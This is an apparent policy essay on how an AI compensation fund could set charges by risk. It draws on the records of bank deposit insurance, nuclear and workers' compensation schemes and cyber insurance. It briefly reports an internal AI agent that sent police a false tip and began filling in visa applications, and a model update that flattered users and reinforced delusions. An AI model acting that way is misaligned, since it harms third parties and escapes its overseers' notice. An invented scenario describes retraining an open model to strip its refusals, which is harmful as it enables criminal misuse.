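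Tiers are a compromise. Suppose a developer pays $400 million a year if its estimated chance is above 1.5%, $200 million if it is between 0.75% and 1.5%, and $100 million if it is lower. The safeguard should move C from the top tier to the middle one and save it $200 million, but assessors will sometimes make mistakes. Let *q* be the chance that they put C in the middle tier if it has the safeguard, and *f* the chance that they put it there if it doesn't. C's expected saving is

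(*q* − *f*) × $200 million,

so *q* − *f* has to be more than 0.75. Assessors who are right 90% of the time in both cases give C an expected saving of $160 million, which is just enough. If they are right 85% of the time, the saving is $140 million and C does not buy the safeguard. The fund could make up for less accurate assessors by widening the gap between the tiers. With a gap of $300 million, *q* − *f* would have to be only slightly above 0.5, but the charges would no longer match expected losses.

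Tiers also make small differences expensive. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, where Anthropic also wrote that a factor above two was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If $200 million a year had depended on which side of the threshold Anthropic fell, both the company and its rivals would have had good reason to dispute a difference of 0.03.

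Current evidence might be enough to sort developers into a few broad risk tiers, using facts an inspector can verify, such as whether filters cover every user and whether outsiders can search the logs. It is much too weak to set each developer's bill according to its expected loss. There seem to be no published figures on how often independent assessors would put the same developer in the same tier. A fund could measure this by having two teams score every member separately for a year before using the scores to set bills.

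## Have risk-based charges made other industries safer?

American regulators have charged banks according to risk tiers since 1993. Enough banks have failed since then to show whether the tiers identified the dangerous ones. A quirk in mid-1990s pricing also gives some evidence on whether a higher charge makes a bank more careful. In other industries, charges depend on market share, units sold or past claims, which allows a rough comparison.

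| Scheme | What sets a member's bill | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bank deposit insurance | Risk score and total liabilities | 5 to 32 cents a year per $100, before adjustments |
| Insurance guaranty funds | Share of premiums in the state, after an insurer fails | Usually at most 1% to 2% of premiums a year |
| Nuclear accident pool | Number of reactors, after an accident | At most about $158 million per reactor |
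| Workers' compensation | Payroll, danger of the work and own past claims | Varies by state and occupation |
| Oil-spill fund | Barrels of oil | 9 cents a barrel through 2025 |
| Vaccine injury fund | Doses sold and diseases each dose prevents | 75 cents per disease |
| Cyber insurance | Mostly revenue and sector | Each insurer sets its own |

### Flat rates and the first tiers for banks

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, repays depositors up to $250,000 each when a bank fails. Banks pay premiums into its insurance fund. For nearly sixty years they all paid the same rate, so a reckless bank paid no more than a cautious one of the same size. The rate was at first about 8.3 cents a year per $100 of deposits. A wave of bank failures in the 1980s drained the fund, and in 1991 Congress ordered the FDIC to base premiums on risk.

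The FDIC used two measures to sort banks into nine groups. One was capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the fund lose anything. The other was the confidential rating that government examiners give each bank, from 1 (best) to 5. The FDIC thought examiners learned more from their visits than anyone could from published accounts, but it included capital because it also wanted a measure that a weak bank could improve quickly and be rewarded for.

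*A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) reports how often banks in each group failed within five years. It uses data from 1985 to 2000 and assigns banks from before the groups existed to the ones they would have been in. The table gives each group's initial premium per $100 of deposits, followed by its failure rate.

| | Examiners' rating 1 or 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 or 5 |
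|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 23¢, 0.77% | 26¢, 2.67% | 29¢, 6.78% |
| Adequately capitalised | 26¢, 2.03% | 29¢, 5.51% | 30¢, 14.43% |
| Less than adequately capitalised | 29¢, 2.30% | 30¢, 7.10% | 31¢, 28.84% |

The groups ranked banks well by risk, but prices varied little between them. Banks in the worst group failed about 37 times as often as those in the best and paid 35% more. If the FDIC had charged the best group 23 cents per $100 of deposits and raised the other prices in proportion to failures, the worst group would have owed more than $8, which would probably have caused many of its banks to fail. The FDIC also needed to refill its fund, and most of the money had to come from the best group because most banks were in it. An AI fund would have the same difficulty charging in proportion to risk if its riskiest member were also one of its poorest.

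### What banks did when the prices diverged

The failure rates show that the groups reflected banks' risk, but not that charging for risk changed what banks did. The best evidence on whether it did is *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard* (Shoukry, 2024), a study by an FDIC economist.

In the mid-1990s the FDIC ran two funds, one mainly for banks and the other mainly for savings institutions. The law lowered premiums once a fund reached its target size. The bank fund reached its target in the second quarter of 1995, well before the other, and the FDIC cut premiums most for that fund's safest members. For the next six quarters, institutions with the same risk profile paid different premiums depending on which fund they belonged to.

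The bank fund also raised its charges more steeply with risk than the savings fund did, according to the FDIC's *Historical Information on Assessment Rates* (2024). A well-capitalised institution that fell from the examiners' best group to their worst paid 17 cents more per $100 of deposits in the bank fund, but only 6 cents more in the savings fund.

Shoukry compared similar members of the two funds before, during and after this period. Risky institutions were more likely to become safer when doing so would save them more money, and safe institutions were more likely to stay safe when becoming risky would cost them more. The price differences were fairly small, which suggests that a fund can have some effect without charging exactly the expected loss.

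The institutions also tried to avoid the higher premiums. Those in the more expensive fund reduced deposits as a share of their liabilities by about 1.2 percentage points and borrowed instead from the Federal Home Loan Banks, because the FDIC charged nothing on such loans. Some institutions that held deposits in both funds moved deposits into the cheaper one. Even so, the difference in premiums left a gap in returns equal to about a fifth of what members of the more expensive fund had been earning on their assets.

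Institutions paying the higher rates also held less cash and lent more, apparently to recover lost profit. Raising a charge can therefore have the opposite effect to making it rise more steeply with risk. A large charge rewards care if it falls when a member becomes safer, but if it stays the same, it may just push the member to seek more income.

Congress later closed one way for banks to avoid the charges. Since 2011 the FDIC has charged banks on nearly all their liabilities, not only their deposits. A study for the Bank for International Settlements, which Garnett and colleagues cite, found that American banks then shifted their funding back towards deposits, while American branches of foreign banks, unaffected by the change, did not. An AI fund that charged only for models offered to the public might create a similar loophole by encouraging developers to use their riskiest models internally.

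Shoukry's results cover a year and a half in which few banks were in trouble, so they can't show whether banks that became safer would survive a crisis ten years later. They are still much better evidence than exists for most compensation funds. Shoukry also reviews comparisons between countries, which show less moral hazard where deposit insurers charge by risk. At the end of 2018, fewer than half the members of the International Association of Deposit Insurers charged by risk.

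### What the bank score missed before 2008

In 1996, soon after the FDIC began charging banks by risk, Congress barred it from charging well-capitalised, highly rated banks while its fund was above target. For about ten years, more than 95% of banks paid nothing. By 2005, more than 1,100 new banks, holding $262 billion in deposits, had never paid a premium. During this period, banks made many of the loans that would later ruin them, and a bank in the top group could take more risk without paying a premium as long as it stayed in that group.

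Congress lifted the ban in 2006. From 2007, the FDIC sorted banks into four tiers and varied the price within the safest one from 5 to 7 cents. Garnett and colleagues report the failure rates for banks that the FDIC placed in these tiers between 2007 and 2012.

| Tier | Price in 2007–2008, per $100 | Failed within five years |
|---|---|---|
| I, safest quarter | 5¢ to 7¢ for the whole tier | 0.51% |
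| I, riskiest quarter | | 4.57% |
| II | 10¢ | 4.82% |
| III | 28¢ | 13.09% |
| IV | 43¢ | 60.60% |

The ranking held up again, even through a severe crisis. But the riskiest quarter of the top tier failed nine times as often as the safest quarter, and their prices differed by at most two cents.

The score was also much better at identifying banks already in trouble than at predicting which ones would get into it. The FDIC later measured how well its method for small banks separated those that failed over the next three years from those that survived. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, the method scored 0.90 at the end of 2009, when the losses were already obvious, but only 0.35 at the end of 2006, when a warning would have been most useful. The method used a model that predicted whether examiners would downgrade a bank within a year, because there were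 hardly any recent bank failures to study.

The revised method the FDIC adopted in 2016 would have scored 0.70 for 2006. That comparison is biased in the method's favor, because its designers built it from data that included the failures it was supposed to predict.

Premiums were also lowest while banks were taking the risks that the charge was meant to discourage, and they rose after the damage. The fund ran short in 2008, and by April 2009 healthy banks were paying 12 to 16 cents, more than twice as much as two years earlier.

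### How the present score works

The Congressional Research Service's *Deposit Insurance and the Failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* says the law requires each bank's rate to be tied to its probability of causing the deposit insurance fund a loss. The bank pays that rate on its total assets minus its tangible equity, an amount roughly equal to what it owes others.

For a large bank, the FDIC begins with a performance score. Examiners' ratings make up 30% of it, measures of how well the bank's assets would withstand a crisis 50%, and measures of how well its funding would do so 20%. The FDIC multiplies the result by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, depending on how much the fund would lose if the bank failed. This gives a total score *S*, which it limits to between 30 and 90. At present rates, and before adjustments, the price in cents per $100 is

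5 + 27 × (1.4245 × (*S* ÷ 100)³ − 0.0385).

A bank with a score of 60 pays about 12 cents a year per $100 of liabilities, and one with a score of 80 pays about 24. Because the formula cubes the score, the riskiest banks save the most by lowering theirs. A bank with $100 billion of liabilities saves about $65 million a year by lowering its score from 80 to 70, but about $35 million by lowering it from 60 to 50.

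Few large banks have failed, so the FDIC could not choose its measures by looking at failures alone. Its staff ranked large banks by how risky they judged them to be at the end of 2009, then picked the financial measures that would have predicted this ranking up to three years ahead. The new measures for 2006 predicted the ranking more than twice as well as the old ones did. But this result depends on the staff having ranked the banks correctly, and they did the ranking after seeing which banks had got into trouble. An AI fund would also have to rely on expert judgement, but its experts would not have a crisis to learn from first.

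### The bank failures of 2023

In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, one of the twenty largest banks in the United States, collapsed in two days. Technology companies had deposited large sums there, and about 94% of that money exceeded the insurance limit. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. When depositors noticed, they withdrew $42 billion in a day.

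The score captured this danger poorly. Its main measure of stable funding counted ordinary account balances as dependable, even balances above the insurance limit, which were the most likely to be withdrawn. The examiners did not make up for this flaw. Rosengren and Comati argue in *Failure of SVB Oversight* that the bank's poor risk management went back years, and that American supervision encourages forceful action only after risks have turned into losses, not when a bank first takes them on. The reforms after 2008 were meant to fix much the same fault in the pricing.

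The government then protected all depositors, including those with more than the insured limit, at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend. The law required the FDIC to recover the cost from other banks through a special assessment. The FDIC charged each bank on its uninsured deposits above $5 billion at the end of 2022. The rate was 3.36 cents per $100 for each of the first seven quarters, and the FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025) cut it to 2.97 cents for the eighth to avoid collecting too much. A bank with $7.5 billion of uninsured deposits therefore paid $840,000 in each of the first seven quarters and about $6.6 million in total.

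Under this assessment, a bank's bill depended on how much it held of the kind of deposit that had caused the panic, however well it had managed its own risks, and nothing it did afterwards could reduce the bill. The fund had thirty years' experience of pricing risk, but it used a simpler formula for a loss it had not anticipated when it set its regular charges. The rescue may also have done some harm. The GAO, Congress's auditor, warned in January 2025 that protecting all deposits can weaken the incentive for banks and depositors to manage risk.

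The fund has since recovered, and pressure to charge less has returned. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting base rates by two cents for small banks and one cent for large ones, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). Large banks could save up to one cent more by becoming easier to wind up if they fail. Unlike the 1996 law, the proposal would lower premiums overall but largely preserve the gap between what safe and risky banks pay, which is what rewards care.

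### Insurance guaranty funds

Friedman modelled his proposal on insurance guaranty funds, which usually pay a failed insurer's customers up to a few hundred thousand dollars each. In nearly every state, the surviving insurers contribute only after a failure, in proportion to the premiums they collect there. Many can recover part of the cost through tax credits or higher prices.

A careless insurer pays no more into a state guaranty fund than a careful one with the same sales, and once it has failed it pays nothing. In theory, its competitors could make up for this by watching it closely. Lee, Mayers and Smith (1997) tested whether this happens in *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking*, using the fact that states created their funds for property and liability insurers at different times. After a state created its fund, insurers owned by shareholders moved into riskier investments, but mutual insurers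 did not. Shareholders keep the profits when a risky investment succeeds and can leave the fund to pay when it fails, whereas the owners of a mutual are the people it insures.

That counts against relying on rivals, but another study is more encouraging. *The Role of Monitoring in Reducing the Moral Hazard Problem Associated with Government Guarantees* (Brewer, Mondschean and Strahan, 1997) compared life insurers in states where taxpayers ultimately bore the cost of failures with those in states where the industry did. Insurers held riskier assets where taxpayers paid. Companies seem to restrain one another somewhat when their own money is at stake, perhaps by pressing regulators to act. This is weaker evidence than Shoukry's, because the states may have differed in other ways, such as how strict their regulators were.

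The two findings are compatible, because a guarantee funded by rivals may be better for safety than one funded by taxpayers but worse than no guarantee at all.

### Nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs who pays for a nuclear accident in the United States. An operator must buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator owes an equal amount for each reactor it runs, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a possible surcharge for legal costs. With around 95 reactors, these payments could raise about $15 billion. Congress would have to decide how to pay for anything beyond that.

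The assessment is the same for every reactor, so a company that owns twenty pays twenty times as much as a company with one. This bases contributions on size and gives the operator at fault very little reason to be careful. Suppose an accident costs $10 billion. Insurance covers the first $500 million, and the other $9.5 billion is split equally among all reactors, including the one that had the accident, at $100 million each. A precaution that lowered the yearly chance of such an accident by one in 10,000 would be worth $1 million a year to society but would save the operator only about $10,000 a year in assessments.

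Nuclear operators have other reasons to take care, including the risk of losing the plant. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while the owner lost a nearly new reactor and faced a cleanup costing around $1 billion. No accident has triggered the second layer.

Inspection probably does more for safety than either layer. Trout describes how American Nuclear Insurers regularly sends specialised engineers into plants and shares their recommendations with operators. It has a monopoly on the private liability cover, so it cannot lose a customer by being strict. The operators also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which mainly insures the plants themselves. To belong to it, they must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after Three Mile Island to police itself. The institute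 inspects and grades plants, and a poor grade can raise a plant's premium at the mutual.

The institute's power comes more from escalating warnings than from financial charges. In one case Trout cites, a utility had ignored warnings, so the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. That risk is likely to influence managers more than a higher premium would.

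Safety did improve. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. It is unclear how much of this was due to the insurers or the institute, because the federal regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island and frequent shutdowns lose a plant money. No study comparable to Shoukry's separates these causes, and one would be hard to design because every operator belongs to the same institutions.

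### Workers' compensation

American employers must generally insure their workers against injuries on the job, whoever was at fault. This is the largest test of experience rating. In simplified form, an employer's premium is

payroll × rate for the occupation × (1 + *Z* × (*A* ÷ *E* − 1)),

where *A* is the employer's actual losses over a recent three-year period, *E* is the losses expected of a typical employer of that size in the same trade, and *Z*, between 0 and 1, is how much weight the insurer gives to the record. Large employers have a high *Z* because their records contain many injuries. For a small firm a single accident may be bad luck, so *Z* is low, and the smallest firms have no experience rating at all.

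Suppose a roofing company has a payroll of $2 million and the rate is $10 per $100 of payroll, so its starting premium is $200,000. The insurer expects losses of $120,000 and sets *Z* at 0.4. If actual losses are $60,000, the company pays $160,000. If they are $180,000, it pays $240,000.

Workers' compensation seems to save lives. Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, compared death rates at work with the generosity of the benefits that employers had to fund. They estimated that without workers' compensation, job fatality rates in the United States would be more than a fifth higher. Deaths are hard to hide, so the difference probably reflects safer workplaces and not just underreporting. But the study measures the overall effect of making injuries expensive for employers, and experience rating is only one part of that.

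When injuries are less serious, an employer can lower its premium without preventing them. In most states the formula counts only 30% of a claim if the worker needed medical treatment but did not miss enough work to receive compensation for lost wages. An employer can therefore save money by bringing an injured worker back early on light duties, which may or may not be good for the worker. It can also contest the claim or discourage the worker from filing one.

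Thomason and Pozzebon (2002), in *Determinants of Firm Workplace Health and Safety and Claims Management Practices*, surveyed about 450 firms in Quebec and found that those whose workers' compensation premiums depended more on their own record put more effort into safety but also managed claims more aggressively. A fall in the number of claims is therefore a poor measure of safety on its own. AI developers would have more room to manage claims aggressively than these firms did, because injured workers know they are hurt, while the only evidence that an AI system misbehaved may be in the developer's own logs.

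### Levies on oil and vaccines

The US oil-spill fund and the vaccine injury fund charge by the unit. The oil-spill tax was 9 cents a barrel through the end of 2025. The vaccine tax is 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed at $2.25 and a flu vaccine at 75 cents.

Neither levy was designed to reward care, and both industries have other safeguards. A shipowner is liable for a spill up to a legal limit before the fund pays, and the government must license a vaccine before anyone can sell it. These funds suggest that a flat levy can raise money well enough when something else controls the danger, but they are not evidence that the levy itself makes anyone safer.

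### The warning from cyber insurance

Early hopes for cyber insurance were much like today's hopes for AI insurance. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. In theory, insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and offer discounts to customers that adopted them. They would also update their policies every year, while a regulator might need a decade to change a rule.

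The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that it did little to improve security. Most insurers base their prices on a company's revenue and industry. They learn about its precautions mainly from questionnaires, which miss a great deal. For example, a company can truthfully answer that it confirms logins with a second device even if it forgot to turn this on for some old accounts.

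Insurers had reasons to stop there. A proper technical inspection is expensive, and an insurer that insisted on one could lose customers to a rival that did not. Detailed records of an attack could also help people sue the customer, so insurers did not always want to collect them. Attackers then turned to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. A surge of these attacks in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they raised prices sharply. CSIS similarly writes that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify precautions.

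Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same of AI insurance and conclude that only regulation that applies before harm occurs is likely to change developers' behaviour much. Their evidence about pricing is persuasive, but it comes from a market where many insurers compete for thousands of customers. A compulsory fund with a handful of members could afford to inspect each one and would have no rival to undercut it. It would still face adversaries who adapt and evidence that goes out of date within months.

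### The conditions that went with success

Across these schemes, four conditions seem to matter for whether a charge encourages care.

| Scheme | Frequent losses | Observable precautions | Inspector with access | Charges for risk in good times | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposit insurance | Only in crises | Mostly | Yes | Hardly at all from 1996 to 2006 | Positive, size uncertain |
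| Workers' compensation | Yes | Partly | Sometimes | Yes | Positive, with some hidden claims |
| Nuclear insurers and mutual | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably positive, mostly through inspection |
| Insurance guaranty funds | No | Partly | State regulators only | No | Negative for shareholder-owned insurers |
| Cyber insurance | Yes, but the causes keep changing | Poorly | Rarely | Not by quality of precautions | Little |

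A handful of schemes cannot establish how much each condition contributes, particularly since banking and nuclear power also had strict regulators. Still, inspecting customers' operations appears to matter more than having a long record of claims. Cyber insurers had plenty of losses to learn from but could not set premiums to reflect precautions, because they seldom looked inside their customers' systems. Nuclear insurers seem to have done better with almost no losses to learn from, because they inspected the plants they covered.

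Nuclear inspectors could also count small failures, such as unplanned shutdowns, in place of disasters. The FDIC similarly used examiners' downgrades in place of bank failures. This works only if the small failures have the same causes as the large ones. The downgrade model did badly in 2006, and Silicon Valley Bank had no small runs beforehand to serve as a warning.

Trout argues that insurers can improve safety most where accidents are catastrophic and harm people other than the customer, because ordinary market pressure is weakest there. The record of these schemes partly supports this, but suggests that inspections and membership conditions would improve safety more than prices finely adjusted to risk. The clearest evidence that prices themselves change behaviour comes from banks and employers, where failures and injuries happen often enough to test whether prices match the risk.

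A fund's founders can write some of these conditions into its rules. They can require members to give the fund access to their internal records, and they can let it keep charging risky members more even when it has all the money it needs. Congress denied the FDIC the power to keep charging in this way in 1996, when bank failures were rare and few people saw a reason to object.

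## Where the comparison with power utilities fails

California's wildfire fund suits an industry with fixed territories, captive customers and settled liability rules, none of which AI developers have. Some of these differences strengthen the case for charging developers by risk, others favour a simpler formula, and a few could stop a fund from working however it set contributions.

| | Power utilities | AI developers | What follows for a fund |
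|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Captive, at prices the regulator sets | Free to switch | Favours risk-based charges, unless outsiders can undercut the members |
| Choice of activity | Must serve everyone in their territory | Choose whom to serve | Favours exposure-based or risk-based charges |
| Liability | Strict for property damage | Unsettled | Undermines a fund that pays only on liability |
| Tracing harm | Often possible, to one power line | Several parties, with patchy records | Undermines the same kind of fund, and experience rating |
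| Map of the hazard | Public since 2018 | None | Favours simple charges at first |
| Losses | Long records to simulate from | Little history, no clear limit, shared models | Favours a charge for size, and defeats exact risk pricing |
| Membership | Three companies tied to their land | Companies that enter, merge and move | Rules out fixed shares and counts against equal ones |
| Safety agency | Created alongside the fund | Only partial candidates | Makes risk-based charges more necessary and harder to set |

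### Customers who can leave

Households served by PG&E usually cannot buy electricity from a rival, and the CPUC decides what PG&E may charge. Customers therefore pay much of the cost of wildfires. They paid more than $9 billion in 2024 alone, according to *Senate Bill 254 Information and Recommendations* (CPUC, 2026), the agency's submission to the state's study of the fund. The CPUC argues that the liability rules also push utilities to spend too much on preventing fires, because a utility can owe billions even if it acted prudently.

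In AI, the more likely danger is that companies spend too little on safety. Friedman argues that a developer that diverts money and computing power to safety may fall behind rivals that do not. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, as saying that he dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he concluded that they were coming anyway. California designed its fund to relieve utilities of costs they could not bear, whereas an AI fund would have to make developers bear costs that they can now largely ignore.

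Competition affects who pays that cost. Suppose two developers sell similar models and a fund charges each 4% of revenue. Their costs rise together, so both can raise prices by almost 4% without losing customers to each other. If the fund instead charges the safer developer 2% and the riskier one 6%, the safer one can keep its price rise to about 2%. The riskier one has to absorb most of the other four percentage points or lose business. A monopoly charged 6% could pass all of it on to customers if its regulator agreed.

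A risk-based charge should therefore influence an AI developer more than it would a utility. The effect would be weaker for a developer whose model is much better than the alternatives, because its customers would accept a higher price. The effect also depends on the fund covering nearly every developer. If a third developer stays outside and pays nothing, even the safer member will struggle to raise its price.

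Utilities also have less control over their exposure than AI developers do. California law requires them to supply anyone in their territory who asks, so PG&E cannot lower its risk by refusing to serve customers in the mountains. An AI developer can refuse to sell to power-grid operators, or offer its most dangerous functions only to customers it has vetted. A charge based on exposure would give it a reason to do so, whereas each utility's share of contributions to the wildfire fund mostly reflects geography.

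### A fund that may never have to pay

The wildfire fund pays when a utility is liable, and a utility is liable for property damage whether or not it was careless. A California appeals court applied that rule to a private utility in 1999, twenty years before the fund existed, so everyone who negotiated over the fund knew roughly when it would have to pay.

Nobody knows who would have to pay for harm caused by AI. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. That ruling gives little indication of who would pay in the United States after a cyberattack.

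American lawmakers have made conflicting proposals about AI developers' liability. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wants developers to be liable for attacks by AI agents, which puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Illinois legislators considered shielding developers from liability for some catastrophes.

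A fund that pays only developers' liabilities will rarely pay out if developers are rarely liable, and it will give them little reason to be careful. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in their comments on a draft report to California's governor (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*) that insurance probably will not work without liability, because insurers can't price a cost that companies don't face.

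In the three-developer example, C causes $400 million of expected harm a year, and a $150 million safeguard would halve it. Suppose courts would hold C liable for only one in five of the catastrophes it caused. The fund's expected payouts for C would then be $80 million a year. If the fund charged C that amount, the safeguard would reduce the charge by only $40 million, so C would not buy it. Courts would have to hold C liable for more than three in four of these catastrophes for the safeguard to save C more than it costs.

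The fund could base contributions on expected harm instead, but it would collect five times its expected payouts, and its members would object. A better solution is to let the fund pay victims without a finding of liability, as the no-fault schemes for vaccine injuries do. The legislature would then have to define which harms qualify.

Unsettled law also creates a risk that all members share, because a single appeal ruling can raise every developer's liability at once. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. A fund that had set its contributions before such a ruling would be short of money afterwards, even if no model had become more dangerous.

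### Tracing a cyberattack to a developer

Investigators can often trace a wildfire to a piece of equipment. The Camp Fire of 2018, which killed 85 people, began when a hook on a PG&E transmission line broke. The live wire fell against a steel tower, and molten metal dropped into the brush.

The damage from a wildfire has more causes than the spark that started it. The CPUC attributes the growth in catastrophic fires mainly to a hotter climate, overgrown forests and building in dangerous places. Between 2011 and 2020, power lines started about 9% of California's fires each year and four of the 11 most destructive ones. Under California's liability rule, a utility whose lines start a fire must pay for all the property damage, even if these other causes made it worse. The rule may be unfair to utilities, but it makes the fund much easier to run.

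Harm from AI can be hard even to notice. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and had begun filling in visa applications. Kahn reports that the company seems to have found out only recently, months after the events, while searching old logs. A developer has no such logs for a model that people download and run themselves.

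In an invented case, Alder, the largest of the developers in the earlier example, publishes a model's weights for free. A small company retrains the model to find weaknesses in computer networks, and the retraining also removes the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A second company, the deployer, sells access to the adapted version. A criminal gang uses an account with the deployer to plan an attack, then downloads a copy of the adapted version and finishes the work on its own machines. The attack shuts down a payment network for a week and costs businesses $6 billion.

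| Party | What it did | Likely defence | What victims might collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Trained and released the model | Others removed the safeguards and committed the crime | Billions, if a court finds it liable |
| The adapter | Retrained the model | It made a legitimate security tool | $30 million |
| The deployer | Sold access | It did not know who the customer was | $200 million |
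| The gang | Carried out the attack | None | Very little, if the police find it |

The victims need Alder's money, but Alder has the strongest defense of the three companies. The deployer's records show the planning but not the attack. Alder's lawyers could argue that the gang used a different model at the end, or that it would have succeeded without AI.

The model bill from the Future of Life Institute would remove many of these obstacles. Disrupting a payment network would probably count as a catastrophic harm, so Alder would be strictly liable if the attack was reasonably foreseeable and came within the bill's five-year limit. The deployer would be exempt, and so would the adapter unless it had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Victims could still sue either of them under other laws. Like California's rule for utilities, the bill would assign the cost to one company that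 can pay instead of apportioning blame precisely. Trout's proposal to make only the developer liable would do the same. Alder could still dispute whether the attack was foreseeable, and the victims would still have to show that Alder's model contributed to the attack.

Criminals can choose between models, which creates a further problem for a fund that charges by risk. Suppose the yearly chance of such an attack is 1% if no capable open-weight model is available, 2.8% if only Alder's or only an equally capable rival's is, and 3% if both are. Together, the two models add two percentage points, or $120 million a year in expected harm. But if Alder alone withdrew its model, the gang would use the rival's, and the chance would fall by only 0.2 points, or $12 million a year.

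If a fund charged each developer for the harm that withdrawing its own release would prevent, it would therefore collect $24 million towards a risk of $120 million. Splitting the $120 million equally would collect enough, but Alder would be charged $60 million for a release whose withdrawal would prevent only $12 million of harm. Neither method is obviously right. Power lines rarely raise this difficulty, because taking down a line prevents the fires it would have started.

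Simple formulas also work badly in this case. A charge on revenue would miss a free model, and a charge on usage would fail because nobody can count how often people use downloaded copies. Experience rating fails if investigators cannot identify the model, because the $6 billion then appears on no developer's record. A fund could instead charge for each release, based on what the model can do after testers have tried to remove its safeguards. That would be a rough measure of risk, but it is probably the only basis for charging that suits open-weight models.

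No formula will work for some losses. Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse of AI, as they have with ordinary hacking. They don't see insurance as a replacement for law enforcement.

### No fire map for AI

When California needed to divide the fund's costs in July 2019, it already had a suitable map, the statewide fire-threat map that the CPUC (2018) had adopted eighteen months earlier. According to the CPUC's *Decision Adopting a Work Plan for the Development of Fire Map 2*, the map was meant to show where utility fires were likely to start and spread, and where communities were in most danger, so that stricter safety rules could apply there. The state's firefighting agency helped to plan it. The utilities had reason to care about the boundaries, since stricter rules cost money, but they could not have been fighting over contributions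 to the fund, because it did not yet exist.

Anyone can use the map to roughly check each utility's share of the fund. The three utilities report about 48,000 miles of overhead lines in the map's high-threat districts, of which PG&E has 62%, Edison 29% and SDG&E 9%. PG&E's and Edison's shares of the 2019 bill are close to those figures. SDG&E's share of the bill is less than half its share of the lines, perhaps because the formula also counts land and gave credit for earlier prevention.

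Nobody has drawn an equivalent map for AI. Such a map would have to show which models do hazardous work, for whom, and which of them rely on the same suppliers. Trout and colleagues list several measures that no one tracks systematically, such as the share of AI agents that depend on the same cloud companies or outside software tools, and the amount of traffic between agents. Developers and cloud companies hold much of this information, so a regulator could collect it.

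Such a map would go out of date much faster than California's, because a company can switch its customer-service agents to another model in an afternoon. The fire map also becomes less accurate as the climate and the pattern of building change, but it loses less accuracy in a few years than a map of AI would in a few months.

Until a map exists, a fund set up quickly has to base contributions on a cruder measure, such as revenue. California's experience suggests building the map first, as a tool of safety regulation. If a government draws it only when it needs to bill developers, every developer will have a financial reason to dispute where the dangerous areas are.

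### Losses that arrive all at once

California's modellers had decades of fire records. AI's record is short, and its recent trends conflict. An index in Trout and colleagues' report suggests that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They warn that the data are too noisy for firm conclusions. But the worst individual losses seem to be growing. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline a few hundred dollars in 2022, while in 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google over false AI search results that it said had cost it tens of millions in lost contracts.

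A fund that based its charges on the rate of incidents would have lowered them over those years, even though the largest possible loss was rising. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. A pandemic or a loss of control over an AI system could cost far more, and nobody can set an upper limit on the loss.

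A flaw in one AI model can also harm many businesses at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $10 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, about ten businesses have one in a typical year, and a fund with $200 million could pay every claim in more than 99 years out of 100. If all 1,000 use the same model and always fail together because of a shared flaw, the expected loss is still $100 million a year. But the claims then arrive all at once, on average once every 100 years, and total $10 billion, far more than the fund holds.

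Milder examples of this already exist. In 2025 OpenAI updated one of its models, and the new version flattered users and reinforced some people's delusions. The change reached everyone at once, and the company reversed it about a week later. Researchers also found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from all the agents built on a widely used Salesforce product. The damage from such problems is limited because many businesses keep a second provider's model as a backup, each provider runs several kinds of model, and companies can often repair a flaw within days. But none of these would help much against a technique that broke the safeguards of every leading model.

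Shared models are a reason to charge large developers more, whatever their safeguards. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 businesses use Alder's model, 300 use Birch's and 100 use Cedar's. The fund has to be able to pay $6 billion in case Alder's model fails, but without Alder it would need only $3 billion. It has to hold the other $3 billion because Alder is so much bigger than the other developers. The fund could therefore reasonably charge Alder more than 60% of total contributions, even though Alder has only 60% of the customers.

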